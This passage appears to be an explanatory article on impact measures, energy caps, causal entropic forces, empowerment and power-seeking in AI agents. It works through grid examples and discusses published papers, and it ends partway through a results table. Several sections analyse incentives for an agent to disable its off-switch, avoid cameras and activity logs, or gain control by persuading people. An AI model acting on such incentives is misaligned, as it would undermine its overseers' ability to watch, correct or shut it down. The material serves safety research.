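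Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures deals with value more directly. It uses a large set of utility functions, meant to include everything people might care about, and measures how much knowing that the AI was switched on would change the expected value of any of them. This could detect the loss of the archive if some of the functions gave weight to historical records, but someone, or perhaps the AI, has to assemble the set.

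Messages are a problem under every approach. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that a coherent message would reveal that the AI was on, so they allow designers to exclude its contents from the penalty. They warn that this does not make the message safe. An entropy penalty has the same problem even without an exclusion, because a ruinous message and a helpful one both incur almost no penalty.

### A cap on energy

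The 2022 proposal is most convincing for large physical projects. An agent cannot dig a canal, smelt steel or build a million robots without free energy, however clever it is. A strict limit on its energy use would therefore limit how much it could build.

For example, suppose a robot runs on a sealed battery that holds one kilowatt-hour. That energy could lift a tonne by at most 367 metres, or make less than 200 grams of steel at 20 GJ per tonne. If the robot had to power a plan to cover the countryside with factories, it would run out of energy on the first day. This limit would hold even if the designers had got both the robot's objective and its model of the world wrong, because it depends on neither. It also does not require the designers to define a null action.

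*Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* separately proposes using entropy production as a safeguard. (Yudkowsky's strawberry problem is to have a powerful AI put two strawberries with identical cells on a plate and then stop, without side effects.) The proposal's reply to worries about chaos is that the AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of the alternative future's entropy production. That is plausible for plans on the scale of factories and canals. But in the room with the heater, an error of only 1 per cent over an hour is 123 J/K, which would hide 6,000 erased keys.

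A cap on the agent's own supply also fails if the agent can release energy stored elsewhere. A match gives off about 1 kJ, but if it starts a fire that burns 20 tonnes of vegetation on a hectare of forest, the fire gives off about 360 GJ, or 360 million times as much. A short command to a power grid or a message that persuades people to do the work can have a similar effect. A cap makes such plans relatively more attractive, because an agent with little energy of its own gains most by controlling someone else's.

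Extending the cap to everything the agent sets in motion would bring back all the difficulties of choosing baselines and assigning fault. A narrow cap is therefore best suited to a machine that also has no means of starting a fire, no network connection and little chance to persuade anyone. Several capped agents could still do things together that none could do alone, a concern Armstrong and Levinstein raise about a series of low-impact AIs.

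### How many bits a joule per kelvin allows

It might seem that a cap could limit persuasion and computer attacks too, because physics connects entropy with information. Under the approximate budget described earlier, an agent can gain and impose at most ΔS/(k ln 2) bits when it produces ΔS of entropy. For 1 J/K, this is

1/(1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 0.693) ≈ 10²³ bits.

At room temperature, a 10 W computer produces 10²³ bits of entropy in about 29 seconds. If an agent could use all of those bits, it could make one yes-or-no choice every second for each of 8 billion people for about 400,000 years. The archive contains only 8 × 10¹² bits, and its key perhaps 256. So even if the budget holds, it excludes hardly anything an agent might want to do.

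Lowering the cap does not solve this. A cap that limited an agent to a million bits, about the text of a short novel, would have to be 10⁻¹⁷ J/K, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ J of heat. At 1,000 kT per operation, roughly the lowest switching energy in 2014, a processor could switch about 700 times before reaching it. The agent would reach the cap long before it had worked out what to do, whether its plan was harmful or not.

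Real machines are much less efficient than the bound allows, so a practical cap restricts how much they can compute and write. If producing a word takes 10 J, one kilowatt-hour is enough for 360,000 words. A cap at that level might prevent an agent from flooding the internet with text, but it would still allow 3,600 fraudulent emails of 100 words each.

Even an exact limit on bits would not limit harm. Someone with a list of a thousand possible passwords needs only about 10 more bits to identify the right one, and a single bit is enough to specify whether to open a floodgate. But writing random data to a spare drive can use trillions of bits without affecting anyone.

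An energy cap limits how much an agent can do, and unusually high energy use is a reason to investigate. But the cap gives the agent no reason to choose the less harmful of two plans that fit its budget. An impact measure is meant to supply that reason. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) rejects the state of the world as the basis for such a measure. Penalties based on options depend instead on what an agent is still able to do.

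## Causal entropic forces

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a force that pushes a system towards the states from which its future could vary most. They measured this variety by path entropy, the same kind of quantity that Dewar used in his attempt to derive MEPP. An agent driven by this force keeps its options open, however much heat it gives off. They suggested that the force could explain adaptive behaviour in general, including tool use and cooperation.

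### Path entropy on a grid

If a system in a given starting state follows path i with probability pᵢ up to a horizon τ, its path entropy is

S_c = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Wissner-Gross and Freer write this as an integral because real objects move continuously. They also average over everything the surroundings might do in the meantime. Without k, the result is in nats.

Suppose an agent stands on a large square grid. At each step it moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put, and all options that keep it on the grid are equally likely. Far from the edges it has five options at each step, which gives 25 equally likely two-step paths. The two-step path entropy is therefore ln 25 ≈ 3.22 nats.

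In a corner the agent has only three moves. If it stays, it has three moves again, but if it moves it reaches an edge cell with four. That makes 11 two-step paths. The three that begin with staying put have a probability of 1/9 each, and the other eight have a probability of 1/12 each. The path entropy is therefore

3 × (1/9) ln 9 + 8 × (1/12) ln 12 ≈ 2.39 nats.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, gives a rule that avoids listing the paths. If each move depends only on the present state, path entropy is the sum of the entropies of the separate steps, averaged over where the system might be by then. For the corner, this is ln 3 for the first step plus (ln 3 + 2 ln 4)/3 for the second, which again comes to 2.39. The same rule gives the values for other cells:

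| Starting cell | Two-step path entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Corner | 2.39 |
| Edge cell next to the corner | 2.76 |
| Edge cell far from any corner | 2.83 |
| Cell diagonally inside the corner | 3.13 |
| Third row or further from every wall | 3.22 |

### From path entropy to a force

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have more possible arrangements when the band is slack. Physicists call such a pull an entropic force and calculate it as temperature multiplied by the gradient of entropy, which points in the direction where entropy rises fastest. Wissner-Gross and Freer put path entropy in place of ordinary entropy:

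F = T_c ∇S_c

In the corner of the grid, path entropy rises by 0.37 nats per cell along either wall, so the force points diagonally away from the corner. If the cells are one micrometre wide and T_c is 300 K, the force along each wall is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons. From the third row inwards, path entropy is the same everywhere, so the force is zero.

T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force and cannot be measured with a thermometer. Wissner-Gross and Freer found interesting behaviour only when kT_c was larger than the energies involved in the system's motion, such as the energy needed to lift a pole. Lifting 100 g by one metre takes about 1 J, so T_c would have to exceed 7 × 10²² K. The horizon τ also had to be longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time a pole takes to swing through half a circle.

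Listing every path soon becomes impractical. The agent in the open has almost 10 million ten-step paths and about 10¹⁴ twenty-step ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore estimate the force by sampling. They imagine that a heat bath at temperature T_r gives the driven objects a random push at regular short intervals, and that everything obeys ordinary mechanics between pushes. From the present state, a computer simulates many futures up to the horizon, each with its own sequence of pushes. It then calculates

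F = (2T_c/T_r) × average of [f × (−ln p)],

where f is the first push in a simulated future and p is the probability of that whole path. Suppose half the simulated futures begin with a push of one unit to the right and have −ln p = 10, while the other half begin with an equal push to the left and have −ln p = 8. The average is (10 − 8)/2 = 1, so if T_c equals T_r the force is two units to the right. The paths on the right are individually less probable because there are more of them. The computer applies the force for a moment and then repeats the calculation from the new state.

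The force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero, if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere. An agent on an endless empty grid, for example, has no reason to prefer one cell to another.

### Four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer began with a particle in a two-dimensional box. The causal entropic force pushed it to the centre, the point furthest from the walls. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position would have drifted to the centre, but its most likely position would have remained where it started.

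The second simulation modelled a cart carrying a hinged pole. The force acted only on the cart, which swung the hanging pole upright and kept it there. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can easily fall or swing to any other angle. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but mostly in one direction, so its range of angular momentum would be narrower.

The third was modelled on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc represented the animal, a small disc outside a tube represented a tool, and another small disc was stuck inside the tube, which the large disc could not enter. The force made the large disc knock the tool into the tube. The tool freed the trapped disc, which the large disc then pushed around.

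In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments could each push down on one handle of a string. Pushing together would bring a third disc within reach. Although the force acted on each disc independently, the two lined up, pushed at the same time and then manipulated the third disc.

Wissner-Gross and Freer chose which objects could push and which movements counted as different futures, though they did not program the cart to balance the pole or the discs to cooperate. They counted the movements of every object, including those that the force did not act on. Freeing the trapped disc therefore raised path entropy directly, because that disc could then move. If they had counted only the large disc's own movements, the force would have pushed it much less strongly towards freeing the other one. In the cooperation puzzle, they also chose masses and drag so that pushing together worked far better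 than pushing separately, and started the two discs in different positions so that they had to coordinate their timing. The simulations show that a single rule can solve all four problems once someone has set them up this way.

### Possible futures and entropy produced

Path entropy concerns a system's possible futures, so it differs from entropy production, which results from what actually happens. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) describes path entropy as a measure of the arrangements a system could have on its way to possible futures. Other descriptions blur this distinction. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, an interview with Wissner-Gross, calls the proposal a "Maximum Causal Entropy Production Principle", and the original paper presents it as a way of maximising entropy production up to the horizon, inspired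 partly by MEPP.

A robot with one kilowatt-hour in its battery would maximise entropy production by running the battery down through a heater. This would produce about 12,300 J/K of entropy and leave the robot unable to move. The robot would maximise the variety of its future movements by keeping the battery charged, which would produce almost no entropy and let it still go anywhere in the building.

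Multiplying by k puts path entropy in joules per kelvin but does not turn it into heat. The 0.83-nat difference between the corner of the grid and the open becomes about 10⁻²³ J/K, far less than the entropy a wheeled robot would produce by driving out of the corner. The computer that simulates the futures also produces entropy, which the calculated path entropy does not include.

The number of paths open to an agent and the entropy it produces can also rise together, as when a robot uses its motor to open a door. Counting the robot's possible paths would not show how much entropy the motor produced.

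### Why would anything obey the force?

A real pole on an unpowered cart falls over. In *The New Yorker*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernie Davis objected that the physics was "made up", because real particles show no sign of looking ahead. The science writer Philip Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, replied that physicists often explore what would happen under a different law, and that this helps them see which features of a system matter. Davis answered that physicists may admire one compact equation, but psychologists and AI researchers want theories that explain or compute more, and care little about compactness.

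Ball accepted part of the criticism after watching a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica. The video described software that could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so". Ball could not tell whether the software had made any money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulation.

The best defence is that the force describes agents rather than particles. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could learn a model of its world and use it to sample futures internally. According to Ball (2013), they also suggest that natural selection might favour organisms that do this. That is plausible where flexibility helps an organism to survive and breed, but selection can also favour behaviour that leaves an organism with no options, as when Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. The defence also makes the force less fundamental, because an agent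 must be able to predict the results of its actions before it can follow the force.

### Kappen's objection

Kappen argues that the published equations should produce no force in the simpler simulations. If random pushes of the same typical size, σ, act on a system wherever it is, the entropy of each step is ½ ln(2πeσ²), regardless of where the system starts or which way it was already moving. Path entropy is the sum of these step entropies, so it is the same for every starting state. Its gradient is therefore zero, and so is the force. Making the time steps infinitely short does not help, because path entropy then becomes infinite. Measuring it relative to a reference motion would avoid the infinity, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify one.

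This objection does not apply to the grid, because its walls remove moves and so make the randomness depend on position. Kappen also considers walls. If they absorbed particles, path entropy could vary from place to place, but the behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. In the published simulations the particles bounce off the walls, and Kappen treats the path after a bounce as a mirror image of the path the particle would otherwise have taken, which leaves the entropy unchanged.

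He allows one more exception, for systems whose state is only partly recorded, and thinks it might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles. It could also apply to the particle in a box. A particle at the wall ends up in the same place whether a push sends it directly away or bounces it off the wall. If the record contains only positions, these two futures count as one, and the entropy of a step that starts at the wall falls by ln 2. Recording the direction of the push as well would keep the two futures distinct and prevent the fall.

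The same thing happens on the grid. The agent picks one of five instructions in every cell, and an instruction to walk into a wall leaves it where it is. If a path is defined as a list of instructions, the two-step path entropy is 3.22 nats in every cell, including the corner, so there is no force. Whether the agent leaves the corner therefore depends on what the designer counts as a different path.

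The agent's behaviour also depends on its horizon. With a horizon of two steps, the walls don't affect an agent in the third row, but with ten steps they affect it as far in as the tenth row. With either horizon, the agent would not look for a door 50 cells away, even if the door led to a much larger grid.

*Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (Shah and Tiomkin, 2026) criticises this dependence on variables that designers choose. Its alternative measures how fast small disturbances would grow if nobody corrected them, and directs the agent to states where this growth is fast but still controllable. One such state is a weight balanced on top of a one-metre rod, where a small tilt doubles about every 0.2 seconds. The tilt of a hanging rod does not grow. The measure needs no random pushes, so Kappen's objection does not apply to it, and it led a simulated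 humanoid to get up from the ground and stand. However, designers still have to decide which objects the model of the world includes, and to set the controller's horizon and its penalty on effort.

### Goals that close options

Many useful tasks leave an agent with fewer options. If the grid is a warehouse and the charging point is in the corner, the force pushes a robot away from it. Designers could add a reward for reaching the charger, but the reward would have to outweigh the loss of 0.83 nats. They would then have to decide how much reward one nat is worth, much as they must choose the weight μ for an impact penalty.

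A longer horizon helps when options are closed only temporarily. A robot that never recharges will soon be unable to move, so entering the corner may give it more varied futures over that horizon. A longer horizon does not help with tasks that are meant to end, such as sealing a jar or posting a letter.

### Collective motion

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) uses the idea to predict how animals in groups will move. Instead of a force, it assumes that an observer who does not know what an animal will do should treat all its available future paths as equally likely. Some next moves are then more likely than others because they lead to more paths. For the agent in the corner of the grid, four of the 11 two-step paths begin with a move along one wall, four with a move along the other, and three with staying put. The observer should therefore expect it to stay with a probability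 of 3/11, or 27 per cent, instead of one third. This can be a reasonable prediction without particles obeying a new law, and observations of real animals could show it to be wrong.

Simulated crowds whose members maximise path entropy form patterns. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) shows that crowds can also form patterns when their members do not look ahead. Its agents wander at random on a square lattice and stop whenever they touch at least two others. They gather into long chains, which connect opposite sides of the lattice once agents fill about 46 per cent of the cells, compared with 59 per cent for agents placed at random. Andrecut attributes the gathering to an entropic force, although the stopping rule must account for much of it. Either way, a pattern in a crowd does not by itself show that its members are keeping their options open.

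### Occupying future paths

A cart that follows the causal entropic force gets its pole upright and then does little else. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, wanted agents that use their options as well as keeping them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent chooses its policy to maximise the average of

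Σ γᵗ [α H(action) + β H(outcome)]

over all future steps t. H(action) is the Shannon entropy of the agent's own choice at that step, and H(outcome) is the entropy of what happens after the choice. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

For two steps on the grid, with α = 1, β = 0 and no discounting, the best policy makes all 11 paths from the corner equally likely. The agent stays put with probability 3/11, as the observer of animals would predict. This policy raises its path entropy from 2.39 nats to ln 11 ≈ 2.40 nats.

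If an agent can die, following the principle makes it try to survive without being told to, because a dead agent can only stay where it is, which gives it zero entropy for ever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed such an agent in a four-room building with food in each room. It used one unit of energy per step and could refill at the food. When it had plenty of energy, it wandered through all four rooms, and when it was running low, it went almost straight to food. An agent rewarded for eating, with enough randomness added to give it the same average lifespan, stayed near one food source most of the time.

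In another test, a simulated mouse lured a cat round an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90 per cent of the time. A four-legged robot that could fall over learned to walk, jump and spin. All these unrewarded agents behaved in varied ways, but the designers still decided what counted as death and where to put the food.

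A larger β can lead agents to seek random outcomes, which have high entropy even if the agent has no control over them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room of the building noisy, so that every action there sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room, while those with a larger γ spent less because they gave more weight to the difficulty of finding food later.

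β also determines how an agent treats others. In one simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet. With β at zero, the fence was open about half the time and the pet stayed mostly on one side. With β equal to α, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but it depends on including the pet's position among the outcomes that the agent values.

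*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot see everything. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid and has the same five moves as in the example above. Two opposite corners may contain food, and the agent can find out only by going there. Trying to walk into a wall still counts as an action, so the agent has as many actions in a corner as anywhere else, and it visits the corners to avoid starving.

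Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared this agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek states they prefer and information that reduces their uncertainty. At one setting, the two lived about equally long and chose their moves about equally randomly, but the maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the two corners 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. They cite *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), which argues that both approaches maximise entropy under a constraint that keeps the agent alive. Active inference makes this constraint explicit, while under maximum occupancy it arises because dead agents have no options.

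### Making rare futures likelier

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, measures intelligence by how well a system brings about particular futures instead of by how many it keeps available. The futures that count must be rare, meaning unlikely if the system did nothing special, and also valid, meaning that they meet some standard such as being physically possible, grammatical or correct. If these futures have a total probability P₀ under passive conditions and P when the system acts, its score is

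(P − P₀)/P₀.

Suppose there are a million equally likely futures and only one is valid. Passive matter has a path entropy of ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats and scores zero. A system that always produces the valid future has a path entropy of zero and scores 999,999. The causal entropic force would push an agent away from any state with only one possible future, yet reaching a goal often means making one future nearly certain. An agent might need to keep many futures open at some times and make one nearly certain at others. A warehouse robot could wait in the middle of the floor while it has no orders, then go directly to one shelf when an order arrives.

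High randomness does not produce a high score either. Chattopadhyay predicts that as a language model's word choices become more random, it will at first write more unusual but valid sentences, then mostly nonsense. At that point its entropy would keep rising while its score fell.

Chattopadhyay also proves that a system must recognise rare valid futures to make them much more likely. If it recognises a share Φ of them, can multiply the probability of that share by at most α, and does not raise the probability of the rest, its score is at most (α − 1)Φ. For example, a system with α = 101 that recognises half of them can score at most 50. As with the causal entropic force, the agent needs a good model of its world.

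The scores depend heavily on the baseline and the standard of validity. If the valid future already had a 10 per cent chance under passive conditions, a system that always achieved it would score only 9. Chattopadhyay estimates scores of 5 × 10¹⁴ for expert human writers and 6 × 10¹³ for OpenAI's GPT-5. For these estimates, Chattopadhyay assumes that 10 million of 5 × 10²¹ possible English sentences are outstanding, and that an expert trying to write one always succeeds. The eightfold gap comes from a difference of 0.03 bits per character in how predictable the two kinds of text are, accumulated over 100 characters. Nobody judged the quality of the sentences, so the comparison is very weak evidence of which writer is better.

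The word "thermodynamic" in the title refers mainly to the probabilities of paths rather than to heat given off, though one calculation connects the two. A gas spontaneously loses entropy ΔS with a probability of roughly e^(−ΔS/k), so a Maxwell's demon that reliably removes 10⁻¹⁹ J/K scores about 10³¹⁴⁶. That score leaves out the entropy the demon produces by measuring the gas and erasing its memory.

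A high score also doesn't mean that an outcome is good. If any physically possible future counts as valid, a system that reliably finds the one command that floods a village scores as highly as a system that finds an equally rare command to save it.

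## Empowerment as a measure of control

Path entropy counts all of a system's possible futures, even when chance alone determines which one happens. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed measuring only what an agent can control. An agent's empowerment is the most information it can send through its actions to its own later sensor readings. They hoped that this one quantity could stand in for many separate drives, and summarised the resulting drive as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". For example, sugar lets a bacterium live long enough to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options.

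AI researchers have since used empowerment in conflicting ways. Some reward an agent for its own empowerment, some have considered penalising the agent for it, and some reward the agent for increasing a person's empowerment.

### Actions as messages

Suppose someone sends messages with a keyboard that has eight keys, two of which print the same letter. The reader can tell only seven letters apart, so each keystroke carries at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The sender reaches that rate only by using the seven letters equally often. This maximum rate is the channel's capacity.

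In Klyubin and colleagues' definition, the agent's actions are the keystrokes and its later sensor readings are the letters. An agent's n-step empowerment is

max I(Aⁿ; S),

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, and I is the mutual information between the two. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions at random.

Only effects that the agent can sense add to its empowerment. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives the result, this ability doesn't add to the patient's empowerment. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one outcome if the agent senses only which page is open, and as two if it also feels its hands move.

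### Counting reachable cells

If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. In the grid used earlier for path entropy, an agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. If it senses which cell it is in, its 25 two-step action sequences lead to only 13 different cells in the open, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach six cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

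| Starting cell | Cells within reach | Two-step empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| Edge cell next to the corner | 8 | 3.00 |
| Edge cell far from any corner | 9 | 3.17 |
| Cell diagonally inside the corner | 11 | 3.46 |
| Third row or further from every wall | 13 | 3.70 |

An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment leaves the corner and reaches the third row in four moves. From there it has no reason to prefer one direction to another, just as the causal entropic force disappears at the same distance from the walls.

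Path entropy in the corner depended on whether a path was defined as a list of cells or a list of instructions. Empowerment avoids this ambiguity because instructions to walk into a wall and to stay put lead to the same sensor reading. However, empowerment does depend on the choice of sensor. If the agent could also detect whether its last move hit a wall, it could produce nine different readings from the corner, and its empowerment there would rise to 3.17 bits.

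Klyubin and colleagues used this dependence to evolve sensors. They placed an agent with the same five moves on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre, and let an evolutionary algorithm choose up to 20 points at which the agent compared signal strengths. The best sensor for an agent starting at the source gave a four-step empowerment of 4.32 bits (log₂ 20), the most that 20 readings allow. For an agent starting 20 cells across and 20 up from the source, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits. An agent that could sense its exact position would have log₂ 41 ≈ 5.36 bits in either place.

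### Noise adds futures but not control

Suppose the floor is so slippery that every instruction sends the agent to one of five cells at random. The five outcomes are equally likely after one step, so the path entropy is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, the same as on a dry floor where the agent picks its moves at random. But the agent's empowerment is zero, because its choice doesn't affect where it ends up.

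If the floor moves the agent as intended half the time and at random otherwise, the agent reaches the intended cell with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Path entropy is still 2.32 bits, but empowerment falls by about three quarters, to 0.55 bits.

An unpredictable person reduces a robot's empowerment, just as a slippery floor does. Salge and Polani (2017) point out in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot maximising its empowerment therefore tends to avoid people whose movements it cannot predict.

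### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When actions have random effects, finding the capacity means finding the best probabilities for the actions. Researchers usually do this with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, named after the two engineers who published it in 1972. It starts with equal probabilities and works out how likely each outcome s is. It then scores each action a by how far that action's outcomes differ from the average:

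D(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)].

The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2^D(a), rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats. This shifts probability toward actions with distinctive outcomes.

In the open part of the grid, five of the 25 sequences return the agent to its starting cell and one takes it two cells north. If all 25 sequences are equally likely, they carry 3.54 bits. The update multiplies the probability of each sequence that returns to the start by 5, and the probability of the one that ends two cells north by 25. After rescaling, all 13 cells are equally likely and the sequences carry the full 3.70 bits. Without noise, one update is always enough.

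With noise, the calculation takes more updates. Suppose an agent can go to the left room, go to the right room, or toss a coin to decide. If the three options are equally likely, the agent's choice carries 0.67 bits of information about which room it ends up in. Two updates raise this to 0.80 and then 0.89 bits by making the coin toss less likely, and later updates bring it closer to 1 bit.

The number of action sequences grows much faster than the number of outcomes. Over ten steps, the agent on the grid has almost 10 million sequences but can reach only 221 cells. For continuous movement, the algorithm has to estimate its averages by sampling. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), this is too slow for a robot to do as it moves. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a faster approximation that treats the effect of actions as linear.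 It also adds noise to the sensor, because a perfect sensor could distinguish infinitely many positions, which would make the capacity infinite.

For movement in one direction, the approximation gives

½ log₂(1 + P/N),

where P is the variance in position that the agent can produce and N is the variance of the sensor's error. If the agent can typically move a metre and the sensor is accurate to a centimetre, its empowerment is 6.6 bits. A sensor accurate to a millimetre raises this to 10 bits, although the agent can move no further than before.

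### Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment

According to Salge and Polani, agents that maximise empowerment can balance a pendulum or a bicycle without being rewarded for it, because a balanced bicycle gives its rider the most control over what happens next. They also describe a robot that follows a person around a room but avoids narrow gaps, where it would have less freedom to move.

An agent that seeks empowerment heads for the states where its empowerment is highest. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that it does not act out the random choices used to calculate that empowerment. For example, an agent might stand on a cliff because it could jump, but it would not jump if the fall would leave it with fewer options. If it might slip, it would stand a little further back.

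A broken robot has no empowerment, so the robot tries to stay in working order without an explicit penalty for breaking. Salge and Polani regard this as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must protect its own existence. In one of their simulations, the robot switches off whenever it comes too close to a person. Its empowerment is then zero, so it has a reason to keep its distance.

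The same incentive becomes dangerous when people want to switch the robot off. Suppose an agent in the open part of the grid has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off before it can move, and senses nothing if that happens. Its two-step empowerment is then 0.9 × 3.70 = 3.33 bits. Disabling the switch would add 0.37 bits, nearly as much as the 0.42 bits that an agent gains by moving out of a corner to the next cell along the wall. A short horizon limits this incentive, since an agent that looks two steps ahead will not set out to disable a switch 50 cells away. A longer horizon makes the agent more capable but also strengthens its incentive to disable the switch.

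### Why other goals also favour keeping options open

An agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it is not rewarded for empowerment. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that maximise some other reward. It measures the power of a state as the best result an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

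For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to permanent shutdown, and the right door leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three other final states. If the reward for each of the four final states is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average reward for shutdown is 1/2, while the best of the other three averages 3/4. The right door is optimal for three quarters of the reward functions, even though none of them includes a term for staying on or keeping options open.

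The theorems extend this to environments with suitable symmetries, where most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options available. This is not true by definition. In a small example from Turner and colleagues, the action leading to the more powerful state is less likely to be optimal because that state can be a detour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to agents that are only close to optimal, if the difference in power is large enough.

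These results describe what is optimal for most possible rewards, but designers do not choose a system's reward at random, so the results do not show that a particular trained system will resist being switched off. In the example with two doors, shutdown is optimal for a quarter of the reward functions, and a designer could pick one of those. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment is a worse case, because it is rewarded for having options and has no task after which it would stop needing them.

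### Penalising empowerment

If more influence makes an agent more dangerous, designers might subtract its empowerment from its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers this as a way to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do damage. Its example is a cleaning robot that has no plans to spill water but should still keep its bucket away from rooms where a spill would ruin delicate equipment. A penalty on empowerment could apply as soon as the agent is able to cause a change, whereas an ordinary impact penalty applies only once the agent is expected to cause one.

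Amodei and colleagues then explain that the simple version fails because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control what happens, without accounting for how much each outcome matters. Suppose an agent can press a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. Pressing it or not gives two outcomes, so the button adds at most one bit of empowerment. By comparison, a robot free to wander two steps across an empty floor has 3.70 bits.

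The opposite error occurs if someone writes down everything the agent does. Each action then has a distinct effect on the world, however trivial. If the agent picks one of its five moves every second for an hour, the notes can carry about 8,400 bits. A penalty that included the notes would penalise the agent thousands of times more for being observed than for having access to the button. This would give the agent a reason to avoid cameras and activity logs, which people need in order to supervise it.

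The penalty could also lead the agent to destroy things. An agent standing near a vase can break it or leave it alone, and this choice gives it one bit of empowerment. If it breaks the vase now, it no longer has the choice and avoids the penalty for it from then on.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) later suggested minimising only the irreversible or "destructive" component of empowerment, so that the agent could still make changes it could undo. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) considers penalising an agent for losing empowerment relative to a baseline. Rewarding high empowerment would discourage irreversible damage, but it would also encourage the agent to interfere with events it did not cause. Penalising only losses would miss some side effects. For example, an agent's empowerment would be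 unchanged if it permanently locked one room and opened another of the same size.

### Rewarding an agent for a person's empowerment

Salge and Polani propose that a robot should also raise the empowerment of the people around it. The calculation is the same but uses the person's actions and sensor readings. In one simulation, the person's way is blocked by a laser beam that would harm them but not the robot. The person can reach more places if the robot stands in the beam, so the robot moves there, but only when the person is close enough to the beam for it to matter. The robot also avoids standing right beside the person, where it would be in the way.

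A further quantity, transfer empowerment, is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. Maximising it keeps the robot where the person can influence it and encourages it to respond predictably. This counters the robot's tendency to stay away from anyone who might switch it off, but designers have to decide how much weight to give each quantity.

Raising one person's empowerment can be disastrous for someone else. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character chooses its actions using a weighted sum of its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and other terms. The companion kills enemies who are about to shoot the player, because a dead player has no empowerment and nothing in the sum gives the companion a reason to spare the enemies.

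Capacity is hard to calculate outside small simulations, so many later assistants use effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the person's actual behaviour, rather than the behaviour that would maximise it. It can be a poor guide to how much control somebody has. A person who always makes tea at four o'clock has an effective empowerment of zero at that moment, because the choice is already certain and the outcome adds no information about it. The person's true empowerment could still be high, since they could have done something else.

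### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to people

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Ordinary assistants often write a large block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. Ellis and colleagues trained theirs to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

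The Empower method trains an assistant on existing programs, each cut off at a random point. A language model estimates how probable the rest of the program is, one token at a time, and the assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. The method needs no human ratings and no knowledge of what people are trying to do.

The justification is that the next token cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so predictable text must have low effective empowerment. If the assistant writes that text, the programmer can spend time on choices that matter more. But unpredictable text need not have high effective empowerment. A variable's name, for example, can be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. Empower can therefore identify text that people need not write, but it does not measure whether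 the decisions left to them are important.

In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on one of two programming problems. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. One had been trained with Empower, while the other was untrained and could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

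| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
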